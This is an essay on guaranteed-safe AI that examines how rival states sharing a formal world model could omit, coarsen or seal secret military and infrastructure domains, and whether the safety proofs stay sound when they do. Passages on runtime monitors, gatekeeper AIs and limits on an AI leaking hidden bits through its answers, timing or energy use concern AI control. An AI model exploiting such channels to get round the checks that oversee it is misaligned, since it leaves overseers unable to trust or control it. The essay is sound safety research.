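# Hiding Military and Infrastructure Domains in a Shared AI World Model

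## The shared world model and the domains its parties would hide

Some researchers want powerful AI systems to act only on plans that come with a mathematical proof of safety. In these proposals, the proof refers to a *world model*, a formal description of how the world responds to an AI's actions. A single company or country could write its own, but rival countries that wanted to rely on the same AI, or to check each other's, would need a *shared model* that every party to the agreement can read and has approved.

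States have good reason to keep secrets from each other, so the parties would want to hold some things back from the shared model. A model exact enough to prove that a plan leaves a city's water running could also show an attacker which pump to break. The same is largely true of power networks, communications and especially armed forces. Any part of the world that one party keeps out of the shared model, wholly or partly, is a *hidden domain*. It is an open question whether the proofs still mean anything once there are hidden domains, and what the AI can then no longer get permission to do.

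Little has been written directly about a shared world model or the domains its parties would hide. Nobody has built a joint model among rivals, and the people who proposed one wrote more about the parties' disagreements than about their secrets. Most of the relevant work was done for other purposes by cryptographers, grid operators, arms inspectors, and computer scientists who prove things about systems too big to describe in full.

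### How a plan wins approval

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the scheme its general form. It has three parts. The world model describes what may follow from each thing the AI might do. The *safety specification* is a precise statement, in the terms of the world model, of which outcomes are unacceptable and how improbable they must be. The verifier checks whether a given *policy*, the rule by which the AI chooses its actions, meets the specification within the model. If P(harm | π) is the probability of harm, according to the world model, when the AI follows policy π, then the verifier approves π only on proof that

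P(harm | π) ≤ ε,

where ε is the risk that the parties have agreed to tolerate.

Without a world model, one can prove things about an AI's outputs but not about their effects. For example, an AI might set the gates of a dam. Whether a gate angle is dangerous depends on how high the river is and whether there is a village downstream, so proving that the village is safe requires a model of the river.

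In rough outline, approval would begin with people who know the field writing the world model, with AI help, and checking it by hand. Stakeholders would write the specification in the model's vocabulary. An AI that need not be trusted would then search for a useful policy and for a *certificate*, a checkable proof that the policy meets the specification within the world model. The proof may take enormous effort to find but much less to check. Dalrymple and colleagues reckon that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, so people have to understand those lines rather than the AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) wants the software to return a counterexample or an informative error when a proof fails, so that the AI can try again. Once a policy is running, monitors would compare events with the model's predictions and hand control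 to a simpler backup system if they don't match.

All the trust thus rests on the model and the specification. Dalrymple calls the models the "root of trust" for certification and therefore insists that teams of humans audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model goes wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. With δ at one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that bound is about 90 per cent. But someone has to estimate δ, and an outside reviewer can hardly do so for a domain that its owner hides.

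Their formal definition sets three conditions. The specification must encode the risks that society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model, such as a proof or a bound on a probability. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate them conservatively "if feasible". A *sound over-approximation* allows every behaviour the real system can show, and perhaps others.

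That last condition does not necessarily rule out hidden domains, because Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete. The right level of detail, they write, depends on the specification and the setting, and one system may combine rigorous models of its machinery with looser ones of society. For things too complex to model well, especially people, they suggest nondeterminism. The model then lists a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must find the policy safe under every one. They had human complexity in mind rather than military secrecy, but the same mathematics applies whatever the reason for the ignorance.

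An effect is relevant if the specification depends on it, so a state cannot make its air base irrelevant by classifying it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the three-part scheme to AI agents that work through software tools. The assumptions behind its proofs explicitly cover every relevant change while the agent runs, including changes that come from outside. A guarantee can therefore fail even if the AI does nothing wrong, because somebody else changed something that the model left out.

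### Many parties, one model

The multi-party version predates the definition. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 post by David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, sketched a process in which many human stakeholders work on one world model. He called the post an early draft and has since marked it as largely outdated, but its multi-party process is still relevant here.

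AI services draft pieces of the model, and the stakeholders review them much as programmers review code. A version-control system records every edit, which stakeholders have reviewed it, where they defer to each other and where they agree to disagree. A second system records what each stakeholder wants. After training produces a range of candidate policies, a "bargaining solver" calculates each policy's value to each stakeholder and picks one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. The stakeholders then get reports on that policy and on how the world is expected to develop without it, and decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it.

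Kolly and Segerie explained the scheme at greater length in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), which davidad proofread and partly wrote. They expected humans to verify the model line by line. They also expected it to be closer to a collection of models than a single one, since the sciences contain competing theories. In the annex, davidad goes further and writes of eliciting "even differing world-models from multiple stakeholders". The roadmap there ends with an international consortium, to be formed by 2029.

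To hold competing theories together davidad uses credal sets. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, for use when no single one can be justified. Suppose engineers agree that a sluice gate jams somewhere between one and three times in 10,000 openings, and cannot agree on anything closer. An ordinary probabilistic model needs one figure, say two. A credal set C keeps the whole range, and the guarantee has to hold for every distribution in it:

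P(harm | π) ≤ ε for every P in C.

If each jam causes a flood, the verifier must allow for three floods in 10,000 openings. In davidad's version the sets are also convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. Including mixtures doesn't raise the worst-case probability of harm, because a mixture never gives harm a higher probability than the worse of its two members does.

Parties who distrust each other can put both their models in the set and approve only the policies that are safe under each, without settling whose model is right. But each added model either makes the worst case worse or leaves it unchanged, so a wide set may leave very few policies to approve. A reader who summarised the plan in the comments told davidad that "a bunch of the work is being done" by the hope of sets wide enough to catch a treacherous policy and narrow enough to let a useful one through,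 and that a small toy example ought to show whether this is possible. One of the 2023 explanation's authors later reviewed it, noted that no such prototype had appeared, and gave this as the main reason for not recommending agendas of this kind to policymakers.

Credal sets deal with disagreement, but secrecy causes other problems for the design. Its closest equivalent to a hidden domain is deference, where one stakeholder accepts another's word on part of the model. A reviewer who defers on the chemistry could still check it or hire someone who can, while a state facing a rival's sealed module can do neither. The design also includes a simulator that searches for ways the current policy could go wrong. If it ran on an accurate model of a country's grid, it could produce a list of ways to bring the grid down. But the bargaining solver cannot calculate a policy's value to a state if the model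 omits what the state most wants to protect. And since the world model is the planner's only source of information, the plan will also lack anything missing from the proof.

In the comments on the 2023 explanation, a reader worried that outsiders might use an openly developed model to train more capable agents of their own. Gabin Kolly replied that the formal models need not be public "and probably shouldn't be", but conceded that this makes it harder to coordinate internationally and to invite many researchers. Keeping the models private would protect the consortium from outsiders, but it would not help a member keep secrets from the other members.

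### Where the work stands

In 2024 ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put £59 million behind a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. By then the plan had narrowed from a model of the world to models of particular tasks. Dalrymple described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI act only within agreed limits, and wanted it to model only the aspects of the world relevant to its task. Suggested applications included the real-time dispatch of electric power. Dalrymple still hoped for international cooperation. Under his modelling assumptions, rivals could find it rational to take the safe route together if it took less than fifteen years and yielded more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI would be worth along the way.

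ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (October 2024), a call for proposals, presented the programme's platform as the basis of a "global assurance mechanism" with which several actors could verify that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. ARIA required work under the call to be published openly and considered openness critical to justified trust. The requirement covered tools and research, not models of air defences. But the same reasoning poses a problem for a shared world model with hidden domains, because people trust what they can inspect.

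In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected and would soon have by default many of the skills he had meant to pay a dedicated team to develop. ARIA therefore dropped that part of the programme and widened the toolkit to cover software, hardware and multi-agent systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a test case was a formally verified firewall for the internet links that now connect parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

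Nora Ammann took over as director in spring 2026 (ARIA, 2026). In May, Ammann confirmed in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, that the £18 million once meant for machine learning would go to the toolkit. The thesis also drops the old political aim, at least for now. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and that the programme will work on making society more resilient instead. The reviewer of the 2023 explanation had similarly called international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than expected.

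Privacy is now on the list of open tasks. In the thesis, Ammann asks how to produce certificates that others can check independently without exposing sensitive information, and how someone who did not produce a proof can know that it concerns the right system. Existing techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, are relevant, but Ammann thinks adapting them needs further work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on its social-science and governance teams lists one project on the subject, "Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification", by Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang.

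As of late 2026, ARIA, which runs the best-known programme in the field, is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, rather than trying to build a shared model among rivals. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its theorists are still looking for a language that can model and soundly over-approximate a wide range of domains. If that work succeeds, formal models of power and water systems may well multiply, each held by its owner. States that later wanted a joint model would have to start from private models that their owners already guard.

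### Three ways to keep a domain back

A party with something to hide can leave it out, blur it or seal it.

*Omission* leaves the domain's variables out of the shared model. It is the most secretive option, since a reader of the model may not even learn that the domain exists. It also requires the strongest assumption, because equations without a term for the domain treat it as having no effect. Sometimes this does no harm. Kolly and Segerie, for example, are content to leave out the advanced physics behind experiments at CERN. But someone has to show that the omission is harmless, and the outsiders who would want this shown cannot inspect the omitted domain.

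*Coarse-graining* replaces a domain's detail with fewer, rougher variables, such as ranges or averages. A region's total demand for electricity might replace the demand at each substation. All modellers do this, if only to keep the computation manageable. Kolly expected a fine model of chemistry and physics and a coarser one of economics and politics, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition under which a rougher model can soundly replace a finer one. A modeller normally picks the rough variables after looking at the fine ones, and a colleague can repeat that work, but when the owner of a domain coarse-grains it to keep the detail secret, only the owner knows whether the rough variables fit.

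*Black-boxing* a domain shows its inputs and outputs but hides what connects them. Reviewers might see only the power going into a water works and the water coming out. This shows them where the domain touches the rest of the world and very little else. The domain's owner can add a *contract*, a promise about how the domain will behave at its interface as long as its inputs stay within stated limits. For example, a contract might state that the works delivers a given number of litres an hour as long as it receives 20 megawatts. The proof can then use the contract in place of the hidden details, provided that the other parties have some reason to believe it.

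A real agreement would probably mix all three methods, for example by omitting a missile field, representing a naval base as a range of figures and sealing a telephone network behind a contract. In their plain forms, these methods keep the secret from the rival, the verifier and the AI alike. Cryptographers hope to treat these audiences differently, so that a proof could use the secret without revealing it.

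### A grid with a secret load

A small example helps compare the three. Generators supply a power grid with 1,000 megawatts (MW). Civilian demand, d, is at most 800 MW. A defence site on the same grid draws a further h MW, which ranges from 0 to 150. Only the site's owner knows this range, and the owner wants to keep it secret because anyone who could track h would learn when the site was busy. An AI chooses how much power, x, to export to a neighbouring country. Exports earn money, so the AI has reason to make x as large as the verifier allows.

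The safety specification is that supply never falls short. In symbols,

d + h + x ≤ 1,000

at all times. The example ignores line losses, reserves and nearly everything else that a grid engineer would ask about, and to begin with h does not depend on anything the AI does.

If the owner omits the site, the shared model contains only d and x, and the verifier checks whether d + x stays within 1,000. If the owner coarse-grains it, the model includes a published range for h, which may be the true range, a wider one or, if the owner is careless or dishonest, one that is too narrow. If the owner black-boxes it, the model shows a cable running to the site but nothing about what happens there, except any contractual cap on the power it may draw. The verifier has to decide which exports to allow using only the shared model.

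## When leaving out or coarsening a domain keeps a guarantee sound

A verifier that works from a coarse or incomplete model of the grid can approve an export that causes a blackout, or refuse one that would have done no harm. A wrong refusal costs money, but a wrong approval is far worse because the proofs were required to prevent it. A guarantee is *sound* if every export the verifier approves is safe, even if it also refuses some safe ones. Computer scientists worked out decades ago which coarse models give sound guarantees, though their aim was to save memory rather than to hide information.

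### Matching every real step

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, wanted to check programs and circuits with far too many states to examine one by one (one of their circuits had more than 10^1300), so they merged states. Let α be the function that takes a detailed state s to its coarse version α(s). For a waterworks, s might record which pumps are running and α(s) only how many. The coarse model counts as an approximation of the real system if it includes the coarse version of every state in which the real system can start, and if

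s → s′ in the real system implies α(s) → α(s′) in the coarse model,

where the arrow means "can move in one step to". The coarse model may have extra arrows, but it may not lack any that the real system has.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for the same thing in a world model with probabilities. Let f give the probabilities of the real system's next state, let g do the same for the coarse model, and let a relate each real state to the coarse states that can stand for it. The coarse model is a sound abstraction if

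f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

with both sides read from left to right. On the left, the real system takes a step and the modeller then blurs the result. On the right, the modeller blurs the present state first and the coarse model takes the step. The sign ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows everything that the left-hand side does, and possibly more.

To see why this is enough, suppose that a policy could lead to a flood in the real world. If we coarsen each state in the run of events leading to the flood, every step still has a matching arrow in the coarse model. The coarse run therefore also ends in a flood, as long as the coarsening doesn't merge flooded states with dry ones. So if a verifier proves that the coarse model has no floods, it also rules out the real flood. Clarke and colleagues prove this for properties that hold on all runs, including both "the town never floods" and "the power always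 comes back". Probability bounds work in much the same way. As with a credal set, a bound that holds for every distribution the coarse model allows also holds in reality, provided that the true distribution is among them.

A flood in the coarse model doesn't prove that the real system can flood, because it may come from an extra arrow. Engineers usually deal with a suspected false alarm by refinement. They trace the run that led to it and check whether the real system could follow that run. If it couldn't, they split the coarse states that made the run possible. When the domain is hidden, only its owner can do this, and each split reveals a little more about the part of the domain that blocked the plan. A rival who could choose which plans to submit might learn a good deal from the splits.

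### Routes that exist only in the coarse model

A coarse model may contain transitions that the original system lacks. These don't affect the soundness of a proof that nothing bad can happen, but they can invalidate a proof that something good can happen. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) gives an example with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Merging its values into groups gives a coarse model with a route that reaches zero in exactly three steps, but this route disappears under a finer grouping.

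A safety specification might include the claim that operators can always find some way to restore power to a hospital. Suppose the only spare line runs through a naval base, whose owner has merged the states "line in service" and "line under repair". The coarse model has an arrow from the merged state to "hospital reconnected", because the line can carry power when it is in service. The verifier finds this route and approves the plan, even though the line may be under repair when it is needed.

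One remedy is to specify in advance how the system will return to safety. Clarke and colleagues note that proving a system never gets stuck requires a stronger property about progress, which one of the three says in a footnote is what people really want anyway. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a suitable design, in which the advanced AI may enter only states from which a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. If "could" means that the backup controller succeeds on every run, the claim is again about all runs, and extra transitions in the model can cause only wrong refusals.

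The alternative is to keep a second coarse model containing only steps that the real system can certainly take. Computer scientists call these steps *must* transitions, and they call the steps of an over-approximation *may* transitions. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) uses must transitions to prove that some run exists and may transitions to prove things about all runs. In the hospital's case, a must transition would be an assurance that the base can reconnect the line whatever state the line is in. This assurance is really a contract, because the owner would have to keep the line in working order.

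### Merging that loses nothing, and intervals for when it does

Merged states sometimes form an exact model, with no extra behaviour at all. For systems with probabilities, mathematicians call the condition *lumpability*. A grouping of states is lumpable if, for any two states s and t in the same group and for every group C,

P(s → C) = P(t → C),

where P(s → C) is the probability of moving from s to any state in C. The exact position within a group then gives no help in predicting which group comes next.

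Suppose a waterworks has three pumps, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day, and nobody repairs them. If one pump is already broken, the chance that at least one of the others fails today is 1 − 0.99², just under 2 per cent, whichever pump is broken. The owner can therefore publish an exact model that tracks only the number of broken pumps, without revealing which ones they are. Now suppose that one pump is old and has a 3 per cent chance of failing. If the old pump is the broken one, the risk is still just under 2 per cent. If a new pump is broken, the risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or almost 4 per cent, so a model that tracks only the number of broken pumps can no longer give a single figure that is right in both cases.

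An *interval model* instead gives a range, here perhaps 1.9 to 4 per cent, rounded outwards for safety. As with a credal set, the verifier uses the worst case, which is sound but overly cautious. When a single pump fails first, it is the old one about three times in five, which leaves the lower risk, but the verifier must assume 4 per cent every time.

Exact merging is unlikely to help much with secrets, because it can hide only differences that don't affect what happens next at the coarse level. It could hide which of three identical pumps has broken, but probably not whether a base is on alert. Clarke and colleagues define a similar condition for systems without probabilities and report that, in their experience, requiring it allows very little simplification.

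An owner also has to consider what several coarse versions reveal together. To verify a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, Clarke and colleagues checked only the remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. This took just under half an hour of computing time, whereas checking the full circuit directly was not feasible. The remainders were enough because together they determine any number below 110,880, a range that includes every 16-bit number. Similarly, an owner who published five harmless-looking summaries of one secret number, each for a different safety specification, could reveal that number.

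### Leaving a variable free or fixing it

When an owner deletes a variable from the shared model, any equation that depended on it needs something in its place. The modeller can let the variable take any value it might really have, or set it to a default such as zero. The two can look much alike in the finished model, but only the first gives a sound guarantee.

Jamroga and Kim (2022), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, automate a sound way to remove a variable from a model. Their algorithm first works out which values the variable could have at each point. It then replaces every step that depends on the variable with a set of steps, one for each of those values. They prove that any property that holds on all runs of the reduced model also holds on all runs of the original, provided it doesn't mention the removed variable. So if a base's electrical load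 is missing from the shared model, nobody can prove that the AI keeps the load below 100 MW, because the specification has no term for it.

Jamroga and Kim tested this method on a simplified postal election. They wanted to prove that the authority never sends out more ballot packages than there are voters, and that the count never includes more votes than packages sent. One reduction removed each voter's memory of the vote cast and of whether the voter had signed the declaration. With six voters and two candidates, this shrank the model from 34 million states to 1.3 million and cut the checking time from 170 seconds to 11, and the proof still succeeded. Jamroga and Kim wanted speed, but the example is also encouraging for secrecy, because the proof did not need every private detail of the voters. However, they started with the full model. In a shared world model, only the owner of the hidden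 domain could run the first stage of the algorithm, which lists the values that the variable being removed might take.

Setting a hidden variable to a default value of zero, by contrast, removes transitions from the model. The model keeps only the behaviour that occurs when the variable is zero and loses everything else, including any run in which the hidden domain causes trouble. Such a model can still help find dangers. A second version of Jamroga and Kim's method keeps only values the variable can certainly take. They prove that if a property fails in that model, it also fails in the real system, but a property holding in the model is no evidence that the real system is safe.

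*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to deadlines and tests it on a simplified model of Estonia's voting system. The proof requires the clocks of the reduced model to agree with those of the original. An owner could therefore use this method to hide what a unit does but not how long it takes, which is a problem because armed forces guard their reaction times closely. The natural substitute would be to give a range of possible delays, but this would lead to more refusals, as coarsening usually does.

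The modeller can leave the site's load as a free variable only if the equations have a term for it, and readers can see from that term that something is there. An owner who wants to hide the domain's existence is therefore tempted to fix the load at zero and drop the term.

### What the secret load does to exports

In the grid example, civilian demand reaches 800 MW and supply is 1,000 MW. If H is the highest load that the shared model allows for the defence site, the verifier certifies exports up to

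x ≤ 1,000 − 800 − H.

The true maximum for the site is 150 MW. The results for four versions of the shared model are as follows.

| Entry for the site's load, h | Exports certified | Real demand at the peak, with those exports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 200 MW | 1,150 MW |
| Fixed at its average, 40 MW | 160 MW | 1,110 MW |
| Any value from 0 to 150 MW | 50 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Any value from 0 to 300 MW | none, not even zero | 950 MW without exports |

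With h fixed at 0, the grid falls 150 MW short whenever the city and the site peak at the same time. The model's refusals are still reliable, because exports above 200 MW would overload the grid even if the site were idle.

The owner chose the range from 0 to 300 MW for concealment, but it is too wide. The verifier must allow for a total of 1,100 MW before the AI exports anything, so it cannot certify even the grid as it runs today. This is a *vacuous guarantee*, a true bound too weak to approve any useful policy. The owner can instead publish any ceiling from 150 to 200 MW and keep the guarantee sound, but each megawatt of padding reduces the permitted exports by a megawatt. With a ceiling of 180 MW, for example, the AI may export 20 MW.

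The ceiling doesn't reveal when the site is busy, which is what the owner mainly wanted to hide, because the range stays the same day and night. If the site never draws more than 50 MW at night, a separate, tighter night-time range would allow exports of 150 MW until morning, but it would also reveal part of the site's timetable.

The owner can even hide the site's existence and keep the guarantee sound by adding the site's load to everyone else's. The shared model would then list total demand as up to 950 MW, with no mention of a defence site, and the verifier would certify 50 MW as before. This coarse-graining replaces two variables with one, and it works as long as the specification concerns only the total. The site stays hidden until a rival obtains the civilian figures and subtracts them from the total.

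The verifier needs the range of h here, not just its average, because grids fail at peaks. If the verifier knows only that h is never negative and averages 40 MW, then by Markov's inequality h can be t MW or more at most 40/t of the time. With exports of 50 MW, the grid falls short only if h exceeds 150 MW, which in fact never happens. From the average alone, though, the verifier can guarantee only that it happens at most 40/150 of the time, or about 27 per cent. Averages suit specifications about totals, such as a limit on the fuel that the power stations burn in a year.

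All of this assumes that the AI's exports don't affect h. If they do, the range has to cover every value of h that the AI could cause, and a range taken from old meter readings may be too narrow. For instance, large exports might make the site's engineers nervous enough to charge their batteries and push the load to a level it never reached before the AI took over.

### Forbidding contact instead of modelling

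Perhaps the shared model could omit the site if the AI were required to leave it alone. Kolly and Segerie make a similar argument for leaving advanced physics out of the world model. They write that an AI that passes the checks will be very cautious, and that the model check would block a plan that risked interfering with experiments at CERN, even without a unified theory of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a proof based on today's best physical theories is trustworthy if the specification also requires the system to stay within the domains where those theories are known to be accurate. The equivalent for a missile field is a *no-contact rule*, a specification that forbids the AI to affect a domain and is used in place of a model of it.

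Such a rule saves a great deal of modelling, but the verifier must still check whether a plan interferes with CERN. The shared model must therefore include the laboratory's boundary, everything that crosses it (electricity, cooling water, data, people), and enough of the outside world to predict how the AI's actions affect each of these. The specification must also set tolerances, since every user of a public grid slightly affects every other. The model can then leave out what happens inside the tunnel.

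According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad would express most of the parties' wishes for safety as rules against violating *Markov blankets*. A domain's Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates it statistically from everything else:

P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket).

Once the state of a system's Markov blanket, or boundary, is known, the state of the outside world adds no information about the inside. Davidad gives an example of a safe limit at a boundary: keeping sound below 80 decibels protects people's hearing, and setting that limit doesn't require understanding music. This works because doctors have studied ears and published their findings. For a radar station, the owner would have to supply the limit, and publishing the station's tolerance for voltage dips would also show attackers how to disable it.

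Outsiders can't check that the list of crossings is complete. If the owner of a base leaves a buried cable off the list, the shared model assumes that the cable carries no traffic, and the no-contact rule depends on an unsound omission. Even an accurate boundary reveals the base's location. The owner could obscure it by enlarging the forbidden zone or adding decoys, but this would rule out some safe plans.

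The rule also protects only the site from the AI, not anyone else from the site. Suppose it allows any exports that leave the site's voltage normal, and the shared model has no entry for the site's load. The AI exports 200 MW while the site is idle, and the voltage stays normal, so the AI has followed the rule. Then the site's load rises to 150 MW and the city loses power. CERN is a convenient example because nobody expects its experiments to disturb an AI's plan. Much the same is true of quantum gravity, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider irrelevant to current AI systems. But armed forces exist to act on the rest of the world. A no-contact rule can thus replace a model of the domain's interior, but the shared model still needs a sound over-approximation of the effects the domain may have on everything outside it.

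### Simplified models and hidden commanders

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the whole approach, would say that none of this amounts to a guarantee. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes at length, Dickson argues that the proofs will "at best pertain only to severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson adds that a prover would need detailed data about the world's starting state, and gives the example of the Mars lander Perseverance. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land. Hiding a domain makes the problem worse because its owner deliberately simplifies the model and withholds the data.

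Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. It might predict only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50, and a proof can use that limit without complete data about the machine's starting conditions. One of Ammann's examples is a guarantee that a virus cannot infect people. Dickson thinks this would require simulating the whole body. Ammann would instead check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it in. Ammann acknowledges that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

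Ammann seems to be right about simplification. The grid model with a range of 0 to 150 MW is about as simple as a model can be, and its certificate for 50 MW is correct. But somebody has to know that the temperature stays below 50. An engineer can measure it in an ordinary factory, but outsiders have only the owner's word about a hidden domain. Ammann also counts on runtime monitors to catch errors in the model. But if a rival's monitor on the grid recorded generation, civilian demand and exports, the rival could calculate the secret load by subtraction. Without those readings, the monitor might not detect that the site had exceeded its range until there was a blackout.

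People's behavior is harder to over-approximate than electrical loads. Ammann recommends the approach for fields with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on individuals whose actions don't average out. For example, the evening peak in electricity demand from a million households is fairly predictable, but a single officer's decision about whether a radar trace is an attack is not.

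A commenter on Ammann's post asked for a sketch of a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another tried to supply one using Ammann's defence against hidden messages. If the AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can either give that answer or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit of information. The second commenter assumed that people can safely withstand fewer than N bits of manipulation, and proposed limiting how often they use the AI to keep the total below N. The commenter conceded that nobody knows a good value for N, and that an AI might leak extra information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.

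The limit may help with people who use the AI directly, but it doesn't help with a commander inside a hidden domain, who may never use the AI but sees what it does. For example, if an AI runs the railways and sends a grain train toward the border at night, the general on the other side may think it carries ammunition. No verifier could count how many bits the sight of that train conveys to him.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically. If the model treats the general this way, a sound set of behaviours must include ordering an attack unless the other parties have grounds to exclude it. The orders, locks and procedures that might provide those grounds are among the things a state hides. If the general may attack at any time, the worst case includes war under every policy, even doing nothing, and the guarantee is vacuous. A third commenter, who had been offered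 co-authorship of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the claim that sound over-approximations can be non-vacuous "risible". That criticism is too sweeping for grids but hard to dispute for the general's decisions.

Physical limits are more promising, because they apply whatever the general thinks. If a missile battery has a range of 300 kilometres and the AI schedules cranes at a port 500 kilometres away, the verifier can assume the battery might fire at any moment and still prove that its missiles will not hit the port. The other parties would need good reason to believe the stated range, and someone would have to make sure the battery stayed where it was.

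## Black-boxed domains and the promises their owners must make

The battery's stated range is a promise about a black box. Outsiders can't see how the missiles work, but if the promise is true, they know how far the damage can reach. Engineers often work with black boxes, usually because a supplier won't release a design or a colleague hasn't finished one. They either prove that the whole system is safe whatever the missing part does, or work out what the part has to do and get somebody to promise it.

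### Safe whatever the box does

Computer scientists call a system *closed* if its own state determines its behaviour, and *open* if its behaviour also depends on an outside environment. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2001), in *Module checking*, point out that tools built for closed systems are unsuitable for open ones, and propose a stricter test that requires a property to hold in every possible environment. In a shared world model, the open system is everything the parties have agreed to show, and the hidden domain is part of its environment.

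The stricter test makes no difference for a specification about all runs, such as "the town never floods", because a sound over-approximation already covers every environment. It does matter for specifications about what remains possible, such as reconnecting the hospital through the naval base's spare line. An ordinary checker counts that route as available if the base can lend the line, even though the base might always refuse.

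*Enriched MU-Calculi Module Checking* (2008) describes the extra work in terms of trees. The runs of a model form a tree that branches at every choice. The checker must test the full tree and every smaller tree the environment could leave by refusing some of its own options. Godefroid, in *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking*, treats this as a game between the system and an environment that may be malicious. A state would probably think of a rival's sealed network as that kind of environment.

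Kupferman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, all this takes exponential time for CTL, a common language for specifications that mix "on every run" with "on some run", and doubly exponential time for CTL*, a richer language. They also find that existing tools work, or need only easy changes, for the claims engineers make most often, including the claim that reconnection always remains possible.

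The larger problem is that "every environment" includes absurd ones. If the shared model shows nothing about the defence site except the cable to it, the verifier must allow for a site that draws 10,000 megawatts, and so must refuse all exports.

### All fillings or only some

Nopper and Scholl (2013), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Incomplete Designs With Flexible Modeling of Unknowns*, study circuits with parts missing. A *completion* is one way of filling in all the missing parts. They call a property *valid* if every completion satisfies it and *realizable* if at least one does.

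In a negotiation, the parties need a promise from the owner only when an action is realizable but not valid. In the grid example, exporting 80 MW is such a case, because it is safe for some loads at the site and unsafe for others. Exporting 250 MW isn't realizable, because the grid falls short even with the site idle, so no promise from the owner could help.

If a design has several black boxes with unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a property is realizable. Nopper and Scholl therefore use a method that sometimes gives no answer but never gives a wrong one.

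What the verifier can conclude depends heavily on how the model records unknown values. In one example, a gate outputs 1 only if its two inputs differ, and both inputs are wired to the same output of the black box. If the modeller gives the black box's output a name, the software can work out that the gate always outputs 0. If the modeller writes only "unknown" on both wires, the software can't determine the gate's output. The same problem can arise on the grid if a generator outside the defence site always produces exactly what the site draws. If the site draws h, the net effect is h − h = 0, whatever the value of h. But if the shared model gives the site and the generator separate ranges of 0 to 150 MW, the verifier must allow for a shortfall of 150 MW that can never occur. An owner can thus hide a variable's value and still help the verifier by showing where the same variable appears.

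Naming every output slows the computation, so Nopper and Scholl let the user choose a finer or rougher treatment for each box. In tests on arithmetic circuits, mixing the two was essential to obtaining proofs for designs up to 64 bits wide, while standard model checking worked only on much smaller ones. A shared model could probably mix them too, with a fine interface for a base beside the power station and a rough one for a base at the other end of the country.

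An ordinary model checker can also treat every unknown output as a free signal, but this shortcut is sound only for some types of specification, which do not include claims like the hospital's. *Approximate Symbolic Model Checking for Incomplete Designs* (Nopper and Scholl, 2004) reports that two well-known checkers, SMV and VIS, gave incorrect results when used this way.

Verifiers can also rule out some completions by considering which inputs the box receives. In their exact method for boxes with limited memory, Nopper and Scholl assume that a box receives only the signals connected to it. This is reasonable for a circuit, but a defence site receives more than the voltage on its cable. The people inside also read the news, so the site's load can depend on actions by the AI that don't affect that voltage.

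### Working out what the box must do

When the answer depends on what a black box does, someone has to find out what the box would need to do. *Modeling, refining and analyzing Incomplete Büchi Automata* (Menghi, Spoletini and Ghezzi, 2016) gives software teams a method for checking a design before they finish it. The teams draw the system as a diagram of states and transitions, in which some states are black boxes.

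The example is a program that sends a message. A first box tries to send it. If that works, the program reports success. If it fails, a second box takes over, and the program ends in success or an abort. The specification requires that every attempt to send eventually leads to success.

The software first builds an automaton that recognises every run the specification forbids. It then deletes the boxes from the diagram, along with the transitions into and out of them. The runs that remain will occur however anyone fills the boxes, so if one of them is forbidden, the verdict is "false". The example has no such run, because every run passes through the first box. Next the software puts the boxes back, lets each do anything, and searches again. If it found no forbidden run, the verdict would be "true" for every filling. In the example it finds one, in which both boxes fail and the program aborts,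 so the verdict is "unknown".

The software now computes a constraint for each box. It throws away every state that cannot lead to a forbidden run, then cuts out the part of the remaining diagram that lies inside the box. This part describes what the box must avoid, and the software records how runs enter the box, where they go when they leave, and whether they can return. The constraint separates behaviour that breaks the specification by itself from behaviour that breaks it only if another box also fails. For example, if the first box sends the message without success and then reports failure, the specification is broken only if the second box also fails to deliver it.

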